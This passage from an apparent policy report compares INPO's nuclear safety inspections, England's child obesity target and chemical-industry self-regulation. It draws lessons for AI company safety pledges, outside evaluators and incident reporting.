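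Utilities jointly fund INPO by paying for its services, and their chief executives sit on its board. INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities inspect each plant against standards that go beyond what the law requires. They document any serious gap and its causes as an "area for improvement", then work with the plant to close it.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says a utility that does badly faces pressure from numerical grades, insurance rates and the rest of the industry. Chief executives attend briefings on the inspections, so a plant manager cannot keep a bad result quiet. If the utility does not act, INPO goes to the utility's board, and the pressure can lead to new management or even a shutdown, according to slides published by CSIS, a research organisation in Washington. One insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers essentially all the property of American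 nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), so a utility with a poor grade can't easily find a cheaper policy elsewhere.

According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority. They had a strong reason to do so, because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against every plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, counts 27 members in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* and explains that the industry recognised that one utility's conduct affects all the others. This makes nuclear safety close to a weakest-link target, so paying for inspections of the other 26 members is a sensible use of a utility's money.

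INPO does not publish its inspection reports. Confidentiality may help plant staff speak openly, but it means the public cannot check whether the grades are fair.

INPO also has joint numerical targets. Gallier reports that INPO's ten-year strategy, launched in 2020, aims to halve "consequential events", which INPO treats as early signs of more serious ones. By INPO's account, the industry has beaten the annual target every year. INPO wants 90% of stations to qualify for its lightest level of monitoring by 2030, up from just under 70% in January 2026. It can compare plants because every station it covers has reported the same types of data for about the last three years.

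Independent evidence on safety is favourable but limited. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, judged the nuclear industry's recent safety record better than that of financial services, but this was not a demanding comparison a few years after the 2008 financial crisis. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

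Researchers cannot easily tell how much of that success is due to INPO, because every American utility that runs nuclear plants is a member, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is typical of programmes in concentrated industries, where almost every firm joins at the same time. Utilities would presumably also have become more careful after Three Mile Island without INPO.

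The NRC was inspecting the same plants. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had sometimes chosen not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The two also work together on training. A board chosen through INPO renews the accreditation of each utility's training programmes every six years, and the NRC reviews the process annually.

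The NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also made INPO's pressure more credible. King and Lenox report that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO probably improved safety, since it found problems and could make utilities fix them. But it worked alongside a strong regulator, so its record gives little idea of what an institute could achieve alone.

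### England's child obesity target

Obesity among English children aged two to ten rose from 9.6% in 1995 to 13.7% in 2003. In 2004 the government set a target of "halting the year-on-year rise in obesity among children under 11 by 2010" (Department of Health, *Autumn Performance Report 2005*, 2005). The Department of Health, the Department for Education and Skills, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport shared the target. It was one of the Public Service Agreements, through which the Treasury linked departments' funding to their performance.

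Sharing the target made sense, because the health department could treat obese children but had no control over school meals or sports lessons. *Tackling Child Obesity* (2006), by the National Audit Office, the Audit Commission and the Healthcare Commission, examined how the arrangement was working. The auditors consulted more than 150 people, from civil servants to head teachers, between November 2004 and May 2005.

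The departments had plenty of money for related work, but none that they had to spend on the target. Over three years, the government had allocated more than £1 billion to children's nutrition and physical activity, including £220 million for better school meals. Several of the funded programmes were older than the target and had other aims, and each had its own budget and rules. The departments jointly paid for a manager to coordinate the work. Local health bodies received general funding, and the 33 that took part in the audit worried that hospital care would absorb it. Schools and health workers could apply for small grants, but had to give the same information repeatedly. One participant in a school focus group complained of "good ideas, but no money to back it up".

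The auditors did not know whether the £1 billion would be enough, because there was little evidence about what prevents obesity. A programme that improves the average child's diet may do nothing for the children most at risk.

Responsibilities were also confused. The area of one regional government office might contain three regional health authorities, up to ten local health trusts, four county councils and 25 district councils, all answering to different people. In the summer of 2005, a year after the target began, local organisations were still asking what they were supposed to do. The board in charge of the programme should have been in place by early 2005 but did not meet until September.

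The departments did agree on a measure, using an existing national survey and counting a child as obese if the child's body mass index, adjusted for age and sex, was above the 95th percentile of a 1990 reference group. This gave them a baseline from the start, but local bodies had none. Until national guidance arrived in January 2006, some collected figures that could not be compared with those from other areas. A year later, Public Finance's *PAC slams child obesity dithering* reported that, according to a parliamentary committee, the departments did not know how they were progressing. Measurement did improve, and in 2007–08 health workers weighed 88% of children in the two chosen school years, nearly a million in all, according to the Department of Health's *Almost one million children measured*.

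Ministers then changed the target to returning obesity to its 2000 level by 2020, and two of the bodies behind the 2006 audit said this was too weak and wanted the old target back, according to CYP Now's *Council targets on obesity too weak* (2008). In 2011 another government replaced the newer target with an "ambition" for a sustained downward trend by 2020.

Obesity did stop rising. The National Audit Office's *An update on the government’s approach to tackling obesity* (2012) gives these figures for children aged two to 15, a wider group than the target covered:

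| Year | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| 2004 | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| 2005 | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| 2006 | 17.6% | 15.0% |
| 2010 | 17.1% | 14.8% |

By this measure, the departments apparently achieved what they had promised. But the child obesity rate seems to have peaked in 2004 or 2005, before the programme board had done much or most local bodies knew their roles. Child obesity also stabilised in France, South Korea and the United States around then. The joint target therefore probably did little to end the rise, though some of the older school programmes may have helped. The auditors did not judge whether the approach was good value for money.

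The improvement did not last among the youngest schoolchildren. In the 2024–25 school year, 10.5% of children aged four and five were obese, according to the Obesity Health Alliance (2025). Apart from the pandemic peak, this was the highest rate since school measurements began in 2006–07. Among children aged ten and eleven, the rate was 22.2%.

### Money, measurement and penalties

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Child obesity target |
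|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Each company ran and paid for its own programme | Utilities pay for one common body | Separate programmes, no money reserved for the target |
| Goal | Each company chose its own | Common standards and, since 2020, joint numerical targets | One national figure |
| Measurement | Public emissions reports, required by law | Common inspections, with confidential results | National survey, with reliable local data only later |
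| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | Poor grades, dearer insurance, pressure on executives | Criticism from auditors and Parliament |
| Government's role | Could pass stricter laws for the whole industry | Could shut a particular plant | Owned the target |

INPO has the best record, but it had shared funding, shared inspections, penalties and a regulator all at once, so its case alone doesn't show which of these mattered. The other two cases help a little. The obesity target had a clear number and large related budgets, but work started late because nobody controlled all of it. Responsible Care had excellent public data on emissions, but its members had no common goal and faced no penalty from the association for missing their own goals.

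A common budget matters partly because it prevents a utility from replacing an INPO inspector with a more lenient firm. A levy could protect AI evaluators in the same way. Some conflicts of interest remain, though, because INPO's board consists of chief executives whose plants it inspects, and together they could weaken it. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions may need to come from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and don't belong to its trade association.

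It also matters whether the threat is to an entire industry or a single firm. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on a whole industry rather than on the firm at fault. A chemical company that did little could free-ride on others' efforts to prevent new laws, whereas a utility that ignored INPO risked an NRC inspection of its own plant. When a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore oil after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, co-chairman Bill Reilly said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

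Most AI pledges look more like Responsible Care before 2005, since the signers mostly set their own goals and judge their own conduct. AI companies moved towards outside checks with the White House Accord, about three years after the first AI pledge. The chemical industry took about 16 years to require certification.

### Where the comparison with AI is weaker

AI changes faster than any of these fields. INPO's inspectors return to reactors that run for decades, so what they learn at one visit is still useful at the next. An AI developer may replace its best model several times before an inspector could return, and the new model may be able to do things that nobody thought to test. Standards that took an industry years to agree on would be out of date by the time they were adopted. But much of what INPO examines is how people work, such as whether staff report mistakes and whether managers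 listen. Those habits change more slowly than models, and evaluators could examine them in AI companies too.

AI pledges also involve far fewer companies. Only six signed the White House Accord, against INPO's 27 members and the roughly 1,500 firms that King and Lenox compared. A small group can reach agreement more easily, and its members can watch each other more closely. But researchers can learn little from statistics about how a pledge affects six companies, especially when nearly all the leading companies have signed.

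AI companies compete harder than the utilities that founded INPO, which had little reason to hide good ideas from one another because regulation limited competition between them. Developers of new reactors may be more like AI companies. Gallier asked whether competition among these developers made it harder for INPO to work with them, and Place replied that they understandably want to protect their designs. INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements, which it needs before it can talk to some of them.

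The largest difference with AI is that there is no agreed way to count its harms. Researchers could measure chemical emissions in pounds, and auditors could compare children's body mass index with a fixed reference. AI developers and governments have not even agreed on what an incident is. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries, and they warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. They relied on a law that made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care. An AI equivalent would require signers and non-signers to report incidents under one definition for several years before anyone could say whether the signers were safer.
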